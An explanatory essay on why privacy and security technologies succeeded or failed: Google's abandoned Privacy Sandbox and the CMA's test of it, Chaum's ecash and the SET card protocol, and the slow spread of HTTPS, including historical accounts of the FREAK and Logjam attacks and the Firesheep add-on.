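In January 2021 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Google's plan. According to AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI And Other Major Privacy Sandbox*, the CMA acted on a complaint from Movement for an Open Web, an advocacy group. Google makes Chrome, sells advertising on its own sites, such as YouTube, and runs systems that other websites use to sell advertising. Publishers and advertising companies that compete with Google depend on third-party cookies to recognise people.

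In a later summary, the CMA (2025) said it had been concerned that Google might cut off its rivals' tracking while keeping its own. It was also concerned that Google could favour its own advertising services in ways outsiders could not check once key functions had moved into Chrome, and that Chrome's users might have little choice about how companies used their data for advertising.

In February 2022, Google gave the CMA legally binding commitments that let Google remove the cookies, but only under supervision. It promised to consult other companies, to involve the CMA and the UK's data protection regulator in designing the tools, and not to discriminate against rivals. It also promised to limit the data that its own advertising businesses used once the cookies were gone. ING Bank monitored whether Google kept some of these promises. The CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox'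 browser changes* records that the investigation ended without a ruling on whether Google had broken the law.

In July 2022 Google postponed the removal to the second half of 2024. It switched on the main tools for Chrome users in 2023, and in January 2024 it restricted cookies for 1 percent of them. In April it gave up the 2024 date, and in July it announced that it would keep the cookies and ask users whether to allow them. The CMA said this plan still raised competition concerns. In April 2025 Google also dropped the plan to ask users. In a report to the CMA, Google (2025) cited the adoption of privacy-enhancing technologies, new AI-based safeguards, and changing regulations around the world.

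### The CMA's test

The commitments required Google to measure how well the tools worked, and the CMA helped design an experiment that other companies could join. Google randomly assigned Chrome browsers to four groups, and testing ran through the first half of 2024. The table is based on the CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025).

| Group | Share of traffic | Third-party cookies | Sandbox tools |
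|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 1% | Available | Available, but testers bid using cookies |
| Treatment, design 1 | 7.5% | Available, but testers bid without them | Available |
| Control 2 | 0.25% | Off | Off |
| Treatment, design 2 | 0.75% | Off | Available |

Comparing Control 1 with either treatment group shows the effect of replacing cookies with the tools. Control 2 shows what would happen if Google removed the cookies and offered no replacement. Google and 23 other businesses submitted results.

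Ten of the outside testers reported publishers' earnings per advertisement shown, and all ten found that publishers earned less with the tools than with cookies. The median fall was 30 percent, and the results ranged from about 20 to about 50 percent. Google's own tests showed falls of 27 percent on Ad Manager and 15 percent on AdSense, two of its systems for publishers. With neither cookies nor the tools, the falls were about 40 and 18 percent, so the tools recovered a third or less of the lost revenue.

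Advertisers also did worse. Outside testers with comparable figures found that spending fell by 42, 60 and 67 percent, although Google measured a fall of only 14 percent on its main system for large advertisers. The most affected companies specialised in showing people products they had already viewed. Protected Audience also slowed advertisements, which took 19 percent longer to appear in one test and about three times as long in another. Three advertising companies added Topics to their other signals, and all found that it made very little difference.

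The test gave some support to the fear that Google would suffer less than its rivals. Google estimated that it would lose up to 10 percent of advertising revenue on its search engine and between 10 and 20 percent on YouTube. The differences in measurement were larger. Google regarded an error of more than 20 percent in counting purchases as very high. On two of its three products for advertising on other websites, more than two thirds of the campaigns that counted purchases after a click had errors that large, compared with 15 percent on Search and 25 percent on YouTube. The evidence of an advantage is much stronger for Search, because YouTube's loss of revenue was within the range for other websites.

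The 30 percent figure was measured while 99 percent of traffic still had cookies, so it does not show what would have happened if Google had removed them everywhere. Few companies had connected their systems to the tools, so some auctions had fewer bidders than they would have had after a full change. Advertisers could also move their money to the traffic that still had cookies. Both problems probably made the losses look bigger. Other problems, such as some sellers recognising users by other means and putting cookie-style identifiers back into the auctions, made the losses look smaller.

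The data also had gaps. The advertising company Criteo found that sellers had failed to pass on the group label for 45 percent of spending in one of the two designs. It estimated that ignoring the missing labels could make publishers' revenue with the tools look about 50 percent higher than it was. The CMA treated the results as a snapshot of unfinished technology. Google had decided to keep the cookies before the CMA published the results in June 2025.

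### Retirement

On October 17, 2025, Google announced that it would retire Topics, Protected Audience, Attribution Reporting and several other tools. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) attributed the decision to feedback from companies and "low levels of adoption". Google kept a tool for signing in to websites, another for detecting fraud, and support for partitioned cookies. When a company marks its cookie as partitioned, the browser stores a separate cookie for each site the user visits. An advertising network might then see the number 7341 on a news site and a different number on a health site, and could not tell from the cookies that both belong to the same reader.

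The CMA released Google from its commitments on the same day. All 15 organisations that responded to its consultation had opposed the release, and several had warned that Google might change its mind again. Movement for an Open Web nevertheless called the outcome "a victory for the Open Web" in an email quoted in MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

Grib and colleagues began measuring use of the tools almost four months before Google's announcement. Every week from June 2025 to January 2026, their software used Chrome to visit the 10,000 most popular websites, accepted cookies where it could, and recorded which tools each page called. The share of sites using Protected Audience fell from about 8 percent in late June to almost none by early August.

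The number of companies using another tool, Shared Storage, had fallen from 20 to 3 by July, but its share of sites stayed at about a fifth because Google's own advertising business, DoubleClick, was on so many of them. When DoubleClick stopped using the tool in November, it almost disappeared. Of the 265 organisations that had enrolled with Google to use the restricted tools, 50 called at least one Sandbox tool in the first week of the study and 41 did so in the last.

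Partitioned cookies were the exception. According to Grib and colleagues, about half of the sites used them, but 75 percent still had ordinary third-party cookies that stayed on the user's computer after the visit. A separate comparison in the study, which also counted temporary cookies, found partitioned cookies on about 40 percent of sites and ordinary ones on about 70 percent. Google's own advertising business, DoubleClick, still relied mainly on the ordinary cookies that Google had planned to remove, setting them on about 55 percent of sites and partitioned ones on about 12 percent.

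### Why cookies won

The CMA's test is good evidence that the tools were worse for business than cookies, even if the exact figure is uncertain. Adopting the tools also took money and engineering time. But publishers earned more with the tools than with neither tools nor cookies, so websites and advertisers would have had a reason to use them if Google had removed cookies.

Adoption data suggest that this expectation mattered a great deal. Beugin and colleagues combined Chrome's usage statistics with archived copies of the 100,000 most popular sites. They found that use of the tools began to rise in mid-2023, when Google made them widely available and announced that it would start restricting cookies the following year. Growth stopped by the third quarter of 2024, when Google gave up on removing the cookies. At their peaks, Attribution Reporting was active on 23.1 percent of page loads, Topics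 on 14 percent and Protected Audience on 5.7 percent.

Grib and colleagues correctly concluded that the retirement announcement did not cause the decline, because companies were already leaving. However, their measurements began two months after Google had confirmed that the cookies would stay. Companies may have left because the tools were poor, because they no longer needed them, or both. Beugin and colleagues also caution that usage data cannot show why a company acted as it did. The data do show that companies invested while they expected to lose the cookies and mostly stopped once they no longer did. A company that switched alone would have earned less while its competitors carried on as before. Websites in the 1990s similarly had nothing to gain from adopting the new cookie format first.

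Only Google could have ended this stalemate in Chrome, and competition law made it harder for Google to do so. Rivals had reason to worry, because Google would still have known what people searched for and watched on its own sites, while other companies would have depended on tools that Google controlled. One company complained, in feedback published by Google (2025), that Google was offering access to "a product that it owns and controls" under terms that Google could change. The CMA tried to address these worries by supervising the change, and it never ordered Google to keep the cookies.

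Even so, the case gave Google an incentive to keep the cookies. The CMA's concerns depended on the plan to remove them, so dropping the plan ended those concerns and allowed Google to be released from its commitments. Going ahead would have meant years of supervision and some cost to its own advertising business. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would have removed the cookies without the CMA's involvement. Google had missed its first deadline and replaced FLoC, and its advertising business gave it a reason to hesitate in any case.

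Google also had a simpler technical option, which was to partition third-party cookies automatically, as Firefox does. When Grib and colleagues repeated their crawl with Firefox, outside companies set cookies on about as many sites as in Chrome, but nearly all of the cookies were partitioned. Mozilla had done this without running auctions in the browser or waiting for advertising companies to adopt anything. The same change in Chrome would have cut off tracking by Google's rivals without giving them a replacement, so the CMA would probably have objected even more strongly.

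## Paying online: anonymous cash, the SET protocol and the card number

When a customer pays by card online, the shop receives her card number, and the bank that issued the card learns which shop she paid, how much and when. In the 1990s engineers built two systems that disclosed less. David Chaum's electronic cash stopped banks from learning where their customers spent their money. The Secure Electronic Transaction protocol (SET), backed by Visa and Mastercard, kept card numbers away from shops. Banks tried both, but most online shoppers typed a card number into a web page. SSL, the encryption that browsers already had, protected the number on its way to the shop but not after it arrived.

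### Signing a coin without seeing it

An electronic coin is a number that a bank has signed. The signature is a second number, which only the bank can calculate but anyone can check. If the bank saw the coin's number while signing it, it could record who withdrew the coin and recognise it when a shop deposited it. To prevent this, *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (Chaum, 1983) proposed a way for the bank to sign the number without seeing it.

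Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones show the method. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 55. The bank signs a number by raising it to the 27th power and keeping the remainder. It keeps the 27 secret and publishes the 55 and another exponent, 3. Cubing a signature and taking the remainder gives back the number that the bank signed, so anyone can check it. A customer called Ana withdraws a coin like this:

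1. Her software picks a coin number, 12, and a "blinding factor", 2, and keeps both secret.
2. It multiplies 12 by 2³ to get 96, which leaves a remainder of 41, and sends the 41 to the bank.
3. The bank takes the price of the coin from Ana's account and signs 41. The result is 46.
4. Ana's software divides 46 by the blinding factor and gets 23, which is the bank's signature on 12.
5. Ana pays a shop with the numbers 12 and 23. Anyone can check that 23³ is 12,167, which leaves a remainder of 12.

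The method works because signing reverses cubing. When the bank signed 12 × 2³, the result was 2 times the signature on 12, so Ana's software only had to divide by 2.

Suppose another customer, Carl, sent the bank 49 and got back 14. When a shop deposits the coin 12 with the signature 23, the bank cannot tell whether Ana or Carl withdrew it. The coin fits Ana's withdrawal if the blinding factor was 2, but it also fits Carl's if the factor was 3. In Carl's case, 23 × 3 is 69, which leaves a remainder of 14. *Basic Security of the ecash Payment System* (Schoenmakers, 1997) explains that every coin fits every withdrawal of the same value in this way, so the bank could not work out which withdrawal a coin came from even with unlimited computing power.

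Schoenmakers worked for DigiCash, the company Chaum founded to sell the system under the name ecash. Ecash needed some additions to the basic method. A forger could pick 23, cube it to get 12, and present the two numbers as a coin without contacting the bank. Ecash prevented this by accepting only signed numbers with a particular pattern, which the cube of a randomly chosen number would almost never have. The bank also could not check a value written on a coin it couldn't see, so it used a different exponent for each denomination.

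### Catching a copied coin

Ana could copy a coin as easily as any other file, so Ecash had the shop send each coin to the bank before accepting it. The bank checked its own signature on the coin and looked up the coin's number in a list of spent coins. If the number was new, the bank added it to the list and credited the shop. Ana's software encrypted the coins so that only the bank could read them, which stopped the shop from stealing them.

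In *Achieving Electronic Privacy*, a 1992 article for general readers, Chaum considered this check far too expensive for something like buying a newspaper. He had already helped design an alternative. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) described coins that a shop could accept without contacting the bank, and that would identify anyone who spent one twice.

In a simplified version, Ana's account number is 58. Her software splits it into many random pairs of numbers that add up to 58, such as 21 and 37, and hides them all in the coin. When Ana pays, the shop picks one number from each pair at random and asks her to reveal it. In the real scheme, a single number from a pair reveals nothing about the account. If Ana spends the coin again, the second shop makes its own random picks and will almost certainly ask for the other number from at least one pair. With 20 pairs,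 the chance that both shops make the same picks is about one in a million. Once the bank has both numbers from a pair, it adds them to find her account.

Ana could try to cheat by hiding a false account number, so her software has to prepare twice as many pairs as the coin needs, and the bank inspects a random half before signing the rest. The scheme still catches a double spender only after the second payment, so the bank has to recover its money. DigiCash sold banks the version with the online check, and in 1997 Schoenmakers still listed offline coins as a future extension.

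### The end of DigiCash

Mark Twain Bank of St. Louis began offering ecash in 1995 and ended the trial in September 1998. By then the bank had 5,000 ecash customers, who together held well under $100,000, or less than $20 each on average. DigiCash had also licensed the system to Deutsche Bank and several others, but none got beyond a pilot, according to American Banker's *Electronic Commerce: Bankrupt Digicash to Seek Financing, New Allies*. DigiCash filed for bankruptcy in November 1998. American Banker's *Digital Cash Pioneer Promoting Universal Card Payments System* reported that DigiCash's assets sold for $8 million the following August.

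Former employees blamed Chaum. The Dutch article *How DigiCash Blew Everything* (1999), from Next! Magazine, describes him as a brilliant but deeply suspicious man who wrecked one deal after another. The bank ING was going to invest 20 million guilders (about $10 million), but Chaum backed out on the day of the signing. Visa offered to invest $40 million, but he asked for $75 million. Microsoft wanted to include ecash in every copy of Windows 95, reportedly for about $100 million, but Chaum insisted on one or two dollars per copy.

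The article has no named author, survives in English as a translation posted to a mailing list, and describes the Microsoft figure as a rumour. But its main named source, Raymond Stofberg, ran DigiCash's finances until August 1996 and was in a position to know about the offers. If he was right, large companies were willing to pay for anonymous cash when it still looked promising.

Chaum's behaviour explains less of what happened afterwards. New investors put in 16 million guilders in early 1997 and appointed a chief executive from the card industry, but the new managers did not find a market either. Talks with Citibank stalled when the bank merged with another company, although DigiCash's sales manager thought six more months would have been enough for a breakthrough.

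Mercantile, which had taken over Mark Twain Bank, told American Banker that ecash had never made a profit and that customers felt safe using credit cards online. David Stewart, a payments consultant, pointed out that ecash required an online check for every payment, as credit cards did. Wayner (1998), in *Electronic Cash for the Net Fails to Catch On*, described a standoff between customers and shops like the one that had slowed early credit cards. Chaum, interviewed by Brodesser in *FM Interviews*, said part of the reason was that DigiCash had come too early, when consumers hardly bought anything online and the software was hard to set up. He said banks had not been openly hostile to the company.

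*The crypto dream* (2012), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, uses Chaum's company as an example of the rule that "You can't make money selling privacy." But companies selling less private forms of electronic money did badly too. First Virtual shut down its payment system in August 1998, and by the end of that year CyberCash earned most of its revenue from processing card payments. These companies had different managers and did not offer the same kind of anonymity, so neither Chaum's temperament nor resistance to privacy can be the whole explanation. They all competed with a card that customers already owned and shops already accepted.

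Ecash had a clearer advantage for payments of a few cents, where card fees would have exceeded the price of the purchase. A news site could have charged a cent per page. But William Powar, a former Visa executive, told Wayner that newspapers and cable companies earned most of their money from subscriptions and advertising. Much of the web turned to advertising too, and third-party cookies helped advertisers target it.

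### Hiding the card number from the shop

SET was less radical than DigiCash's design because it kept the credit card and changed only how the customer sent the payment. It also had powerful backers, which DigiCash lacked. Visa and Mastercard dropped their rival projects and announced SET in February 1996, with IBM, Microsoft and Netscape among their partners. According to the computing author William Stallings, the full specification of May 1997 was nearly 1,000 pages long.

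SET's main innovation was the "dual signature". Suppose Ana orders a lamp. Her software calculates a "hash" of the order, a short code that identifies it because nobody can feasibly find a different order with the same code. It makes another hash from the payment instructions, which contain her card number. It then joins the two hashes, hashes the result, and signs this third hash with Ana's private key.

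The shop receives the order, the hash of the payment instructions and the signature. It hashes the order, joins the two hashes and checks that the result matches what Ana signed. The shop also passes on the payment instructions, but they are encrypted so that only the system that processes card payments for the shop's bank can read them. The bank makes the same check using the payment instructions and the hash of the order, so it can confirm that Ana agreed to this payment for this order without learning that she bought a lamp. The signature has to cover both parts because a dishonest shop could otherwise attach her payment to a different order.

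| Method | What the shop learns | What the banks learn | What the customer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecash | The order | How much each shop receives, but not from whom | An ecash account and special software |
| SET | The order | The customer, the shop and the amount | Wallet software and a certificate |
| Card number over SSL | The order and the card number | The customer, the shop and the amount | An ordinary browser |

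Ordinary card payments do not usually give the bank a list of items either, so the bigger practical gain from SET was that shops no longer held card numbers. Neither a thief who broke into a shop's computer nor a dishonest shopkeeper would find any card numbers there to steal.

### Wallets and certificates

To use SET, each customer had to install a "wallet" program and get a certificate from her bank, a signed file confirming that a cryptographic key belonged to her. For its first trial, Chase Manhattan gave wallets to 25 employees and had them shop at Wal-Mart. Roberts (1998) reported in *On your mark, get SET, wait!* that the bank found products could each comply with SET and still not work together. A single payment took up to 90 seconds. The bank expected a full service to cost much more than planned, and it did not know how to help customers when a payment failed, since the fault could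 lie with the wallet, the shop, a bank or the customer's modem.

The engineers were solving some of these problems. The research firm Gartner found in a 1998 analysis that SET could run about as fast as SSL if both used special hardware and newer cryptography, according to Jarupunphol and Mitchell's *The Future of SET*. Wallets from different companies increasingly worked together. But Ana still could not shop from a friend's computer, because her wallet was on hers. With SSL, only the shop needed a certificate, and customers installed nothing.

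Shops were also unsure that they needed SET. Roberts reported that they had already taken at least hundreds of thousands of card payments over SSL without a major breach. In October 1998, about four fifths of customers at the music shop CDNow typed their card numbers into its web form. According to American Banker's *Electronic Commerce*, the writer Simson Garfinkel called SET a "technically sweet solution" to problems that did not exist in real online commerce.

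Mastercard's Arthur Kranzley replied that SSL did nothing about fraudulent shops or honest ones that stored card numbers carelessly. He was right, and SET handled both. SET's other promise, to prove who was paying, was weaker. Robert Olson, co-founder of an online wine shop, objected that a child could get a parent's wallet. Jarupunphol and Mitchell accepted that a password on a home computer might not be enough protection and that thieves could steal the key, though they expected smart cards to solve this. They thought wide adoption might be "just a matter of time", but it never happened.

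### Who paid for fraud

The weaker method was safe enough for American shoppers, so they had little reason to install anything. Federal law limited their loss from a stolen card number to $50, and their bank would refund the rest. Amazon promised to pay the $50 if the theft resulted from shopping on its site.

The shop often paid the refund. Card companies treated an online purchase over SSL like a telephone order, in which the shop never sees the card. If the real cardholder disputed the charge, the bank could take the money back from the shop, which might already have sent the goods. Mark Greene of IBM told American Banker that some shops reported losing 10 to 50 percent of their online sales this way. IBM sold SET software, so Greene may have cited the worst cases.

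Under SET, the card companies treated the purchase as if the customer had presented her card in person, which protected the shop from some of these losses. Shops therefore had the most to gain from SET, but they could not use it until customers had wallets, and customers risked almost nothing without one. The customers' banks would have had to issue the certificates and answer the support calls, even though much of the fraud cost the banks nothing. In Anderson's example of American cash machines, the banks paid for fraud and could improve the machines themselves, whereas online the loss fell on shops that could not fix the problem alone.

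Visa and Mastercard could have given shops and banks stronger reasons to switch to SET. Roberts reported in April 1998 that the two companies had indicated SET payments would qualify for their lowest fees. Later that year, American Banker found that they had changed some refund rules but had not answered calls to cut the fees that shops' banks pay to customers' banks. The Danish payments company PBS, by contrast, made SET practically compulsory for online purchases.

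Refunds gave shoppers much of the financial protection that SET promised, with far less effort, though shoppers probably paid for some of the fraud through higher prices. But a refund cannot undo a loss of privacy. In *Economic Barriers to the Deployment of Existing Privacy Technologies*, an early position paper on online commerce, Feigenbaum, Freedman and colleagues explain why businesses were unlikely to offer privacy voluntarily. Both sides must agree to a private payment method, and a powerful seller has little reason to accept one that hides information about its customers. Customers also cannot check how much privacy they are getting. Feigenbaum and colleagues expected online commerce to stay with credit cards because of network effects and the cost of switching.

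They also doubted that cryptographers were solving the right problem. Many customers do not mind a shop knowing what they bought, but worry that it will misuse or share the information. Blind signatures would not have helped much with this when the shop had to deliver a parcel, because it needed a name and address anyway.

### What came back

Visa introduced a simpler way to check customers, 3-D Secure, in 2001. When a customer enters her card number, the shop's page connects her to the bank that issued the card, which asks for a password or code. She does not need a wallet or certificate. If the bank confirms the payment, it generally bears the loss from any later fraud claim, so shops have a reason to join. Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson criticised the system's security in 2010 but thought it had spread because it got these incentives right. But the shop still handles the card number,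 and newer versions send the bank more information about the customer's device and purchase.

Card tokens brought back SET's protection against the theft of card numbers from shops. A token is a substitute card number that the card company can match to the real one. Apple Pay helped make tokens common from 2014. A token may work only from one phone or at one shop, so a thief who copies it can do little with it. The phone manages the cryptographic keys, which customers using SET had to manage on their own computers.

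The European Union made stronger checks compulsory in September 2019, when its rules on "strong customer authentication" took effect, although regulators allowed extra time for online card payments. Most electronic payments now require two different kinds of proof, such as a password and the customer's phone. For an online payment, the confirmation must be valid only for a particular amount and payee, much like SET's signature. A bank that does not require these checks must generally bear the loss from an unauthorised payment, unless the customer acted fraudulently.

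Unlike these systems, GNU Taler, a free-software payment system, hides a customer's purchases from her bank, using Chaum's blind signatures. The customer stays anonymous when she pays, but the shop's income is visible, so the shop cannot easily use the system to evade tax. Taler began operating in Switzerland in 2025. Like DigiCash, it has to attract customers and shops at the same time.

The European Central Bank's planned digital euro could avoid this problem, because the European Commission's 2023 proposal would oblige most shops to accept it. In October 2025 the central bank said it could issue the currency in 2029 if EU lawmakers passed the necessary law in 2026. In the planned offline version, two devices close to each other would exchange money directly, and only the payer and the recipient would know the details. This version relies on secure chips in the devices to prevent double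 spending. For online payments, the central bank would receive data under pseudonyms and should not be able to identify the people involved. But the customer's own bank would still see her payments, which Chaum's design had prevented.

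## Encrypted web connections: a safer design that won late

Netscape introduced SSL in 1995, and it soon became the usual way to protect card numbers online, beating the more elaborate SET protocol. Most other web traffic stayed unencrypted for another twenty years. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that browsers still loaded 55 to 70 percent of pages without encryption in 2015. By about 2020 that share had fallen to between 1 and 5 percent.

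### What HTTPS protects

Browsers and websites exchange messages in a format called HTTP. Anyone who controls part of the network between them, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can read and alter these messages. HTTPS sends the same messages over an encrypted connection. SSL originally provided the encryption. In 1999 the IETF published its successor, TLS, although many people still call both SSL.

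Suppose Ana checks her bank account in a café. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) explains that HTTPS stops other people on the café's network from reading or changing the page, and lets her browser confirm that it has reached the bank. Those people can still see roughly how much data she receives and usually which site she is visiting. HTTPS also doesn't limit what a website does with her data, and third-party cookies still work.

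Ana's browser uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached the bank. The certificate links a cryptographic key to the website's name. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that whoever asked for it controls the name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities they trust, according to the magazine Increment, and the browser checks each certificate against that list. An attacker in the café could send Ana's browser a copy of the bank's certificate, but would not have the private key that goes with it.

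A fraudster can register a misspelt version of a bank's name and get a valid certificate for it, so a certificate does not prove that a website is legitimate. By some measures, more than half of the sites set up to steal passwords used HTTPS by 2019.

### Why most websites did without it

In 2015 the five largest authorities that charged for certificates asked an average of $178 a year for one website name, and $766 for a certificate that also covered its subdomains. To install a certificate, the site's administrator had to generate a key, prove control of the name, sometimes wait for days, and configure the server with obscure commands. Aas and colleagues cite usability tests in which installation often took more than an hour, and a 2013 survey that found only 45 percent of certificates correctly configured. Administrators had to repeat the work every year or so, and they let about a fifth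 of certificates lapse.

Browsers made this worse by showing an alarming warning when a certificate had expired but none when a site had no encryption at all. A small business that tried HTTPS and forgot to renew its certificate could lose visitors it would have kept by staying on HTTP.

One authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011. But it charged for cancelling them, which many sites needed to do in 2014 after a bug called Heartbleed put their private keys at risk.

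Encryption also takes computing power, and many website owners worried that it would slow their servers down. By 2010 this was a poor reason to avoid encryption, at least for large companies. Google switched Gmail to HTTPS for all users that January, and its engineers reported that the change required no extra machines and that encryption took less than 1 percent of processor time.

Content from other companies was a harder problem. Felt and colleagues counted 262 requests to 41 different sources when a browser loaded the Washington Post's homepage. If one of those sources sends a program over an unencrypted connection, an attacker can alter the program and take over the page. Browsers therefore block such "mixed content" or mark the page as less secure. A newspaper that switched to HTTPS before its advertising companies did could lose advertising income. The security researcher Scott Helme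 thought advertising was probably one of the biggest obstacles to switching.

The fear was sometimes exaggerated. The technology news site CNET had worried about speed, its position in search results and its advertising rates, but all three improved after it switched to HTTPS, according to Justia's notes from a 2017 Google conference. Google promoted HTTPS, and CNET was presenting a success story at its event, so other sites may have had worse experiences.

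The website's owner had to pay for all this, but an unencrypted connection mainly harmed visitors, who usually had no idea that anyone had read or altered a page. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, blamed the long delay on technical complexity and "adverse economic incentives". The two reinforced each other, because few site owners would spend hours on a certificate to prevent a harm that neither they nor their visitors noticed.

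### Weak keys for foreigners

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. American companies could generally sell browsers and servers abroad only if the software used short keys, 40 bits for the key that encrypted the messages and 512 bits for the RSA keys that set up the connection. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tests a million a second can try them all in less than 13 days, and every extra bit doubles the time. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key in eight days, mostly with idle workstations.

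These rules made encryption weaker abroad, but they did not stop websites from using it, and the US government loosened them in 2000. They cannot explain why most pages were still unencrypted fifteen years later. A server that dealt with both American and foreign browsers had to support strong and weak keys, so Netscape's engineers had the browser and server negotiate which to use at the start of each connection. The rules still did lasting damage, because many servers kept accepting weak keys long after anyone needed them.

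In March 2015 researchers announced an attack on this leftover option, called FREAK. Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, describes how it worked:

1. The browser asks for strong encryption. An attacker on the network changes the message so that it asks for the export version.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit key and signs it with the genuine key from its certificate.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
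4. The attacker breaks the weak key, then reads and alters everything the two sides send.

Breaking a key took about seven and a half hours and cost $104 in rented computing time. Attackers could do this before intercepting a connection, because common server software created one weak key when it started and reused it until someone restarted it. Once broken, the key could be used for weeks. Scans found that 36.7 percent of 14 million sites with trusted certificates still accepted export keys. One of them was the website of the National Security Agency (NSA), which, according to Green, had demanded the weak keys.

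Logjam came two months later and attacked Diffie-Hellman, a different way of agreeing on a key. In an example with small numbers, the browser and the server both use the prime 23 and the base 5. The browser secretly picks 6, calculates 5⁶, and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 8. The server secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The browser raises 19 to the 6th power, the server raises 8 to the 15th, and both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, but has to work out which power of 5 gave 8 or 19. With a large enough prime, nobody knows a practical way to do this.

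The export version of Diffie-Hellman limited the prime to 512 bits. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the work of breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime. It also found that 8.4 percent of HTTPS sites among the million most popular were vulnerable, and that 92 percent of those vulnerable sites used one of two primes. After spending a week on each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Unlike FREAK, which needed a faulty browser, Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself. The server's signature did not cover the choice between normal and export keys, so the browser could not tell that an attacker had changed it.

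### Firesheep and Snowden

In 2010, many websites encrypted only the login page and then went back to plain HTTP. This exposed the cookie that kept the user logged in, and anyone who copied it could use the account.

Security experts already knew about the problem when Eric Butler released Firesheep in October 2010. The browser add-on listed the exposed accounts on a shared Wi-Fi network and let the user take one over with a double click. Butler and Gallagher (2010) said in *Firesheep* that they had published it because the problem was "known and ignored by companies for years". People downloaded the add-on more than 339,000 times within days, according to eWeek's *New Twitter Session Hijacking Tool Follows Firesheep*. Facebook and Twitter offered HTTPS as an option in early 2011 and later made it the default.

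In June 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed mass surveillance of internet traffic, and the threat no longer seemed limited to cafés. The following year the IETF said it would treat widespread monitoring as an attack and design its standards to resist it. Felt and colleagues credit news of surveillance and tampering with starting the industry's joint effort to spread HTTPS.

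Both events mainly led large companies to adopt encryption, since they had engineers to do the work and reputations to protect. Certificates still cost money and took an hour to install.

### Free certificates

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, dealt with both. Two groups had been working on the idea separately, one at the University of Michigan and EFF, the other at Mozilla. They joined forces in May 2013 and opened the service to the public in December 2015. A program on the website's server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate. Let's Encrypt usually verifies that the program controls the site by sending it a random code to put at a particular address on the site, then checking that the code is there. The program then automatically installs the certificate, which lasts 90 days, and replaces it before it expires.

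Aas and colleagues argue that Let's Encrypt had to be both free and automatic. A certificate authority that employed people to check each request could not afford to give away millions of certificates, and a hosting company could not easily switch on HTTPS for all its customers if each certificate cost money. About 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, which gave many small websites HTTPS without their owners doing anything. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates. Running it cost about $3 million in 2018.

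The new certificates also avoided a stalemate that had stopped earlier projects. One of these, DANE, would have let website owners publish their keys through the domain name system. But browser makers and website owners each had no reason to adopt DANE until the other did. Let's Encrypt issued ordinary certificates, and IdenTrust, an established authority, vouched for them, so almost every existing browser accepted them from the first day.

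### Pressure from search and browsers

Google began using HTTPS as a factor in ranking search results in August 2014, but called it "a very lightweight signal". Felt and colleagues say only that the change encouraged sites to switch "in theory".

Browser makers offered sites a more tangible reward for encrypting. In May 2015 the IETF published HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP. The standard allowed unencrypted connections, but the main browsers supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted ones, so a site that wanted the extra speed needed a certificate. Browsers also limited some other new features to HTTPS, including one that lets websites work offline.

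In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning users who were about to enter a password or card number on an unencrypted page. In July 2018 Chrome started to label every unencrypted page "Not secure". Before these changes, a site risked a warning only if it tried to use encryption. The new warnings made the harm visible to visitors and gave site owners a reason to care about it.

### How much each change mattered

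Google engineers give the most recent figures for Chrome in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The table combines them with earlier figures, including those from a Chromium Blog announcement (2016).

| Date | Pages loaded over HTTPS in Chrome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | Aas and colleagues; Thompson and colleagues |
| November 2016 | More than 50% on desktop computers | Chromium Blog |
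| February 2017 | On Windows, 63% in the US and 36% in Japan | Felt and colleagues |
| 2019 | 72–95% | Aas and colleagues |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | Thompson and colleagues |
| 2025, public sites only | From nearly 97% on Linux to over 99% on Android and Mac | Thompson and colleagues |

The figures are not strictly comparable. When Felt and colleagues also counted moves within a page, such as opening a friend's profile on Facebook, the figure for Windows users in the United States rose from 63 to 77 percent.

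Firesheep and the Snowden leaks were not enough to make encryption the norm, since most pages were still unencrypted in 2015. Chrome's warnings did not start the growth either. HTTPS had passed half of desktop page loads before the first warnings appeared, although Google had announced them in September 2016. The warnings may have had more effect on the sites that were slowest to switch.

Let's Encrypt supplied certificates to many websites, but those sites accounted for a small share of encrypted traffic. In early 2019 it had issued more than half of all valid certificates, but only 3.6 percent of new encrypted connections by users of Firefox's test version relied on them. Until that year none of the 100 most popular sites used it. The biggest sites, which could always afford certificates, therefore accounted for much of the growth in encrypted page loads. Felt and colleagues attribute these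 sites' switch to HTTPS to public demand and to the browser features that required it.

Free certificates mattered most for small sites. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reports that in August 2017, 60 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites supported HTTPS, compared with 45 percent of the next 990,000. Among the smaller sites, HTTPS was more common where it cost little and where the hosting company set it up automatically. The site's age made little difference. These are correlations, but they fit the earlier complaints about price and effort.

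Nobody ran an experiment that could fully separate these causes, and they reinforced each other. For example, labelling millions of small sites insecure would have been much harder to defend while a certificate cost $178. The causes also don't fully explain why users in Japan, who had the same browsers and free certificates, loaded far fewer encrypted pages in 2017. Felt and colleagues did not know whether the reason was cultural, technical or legal.

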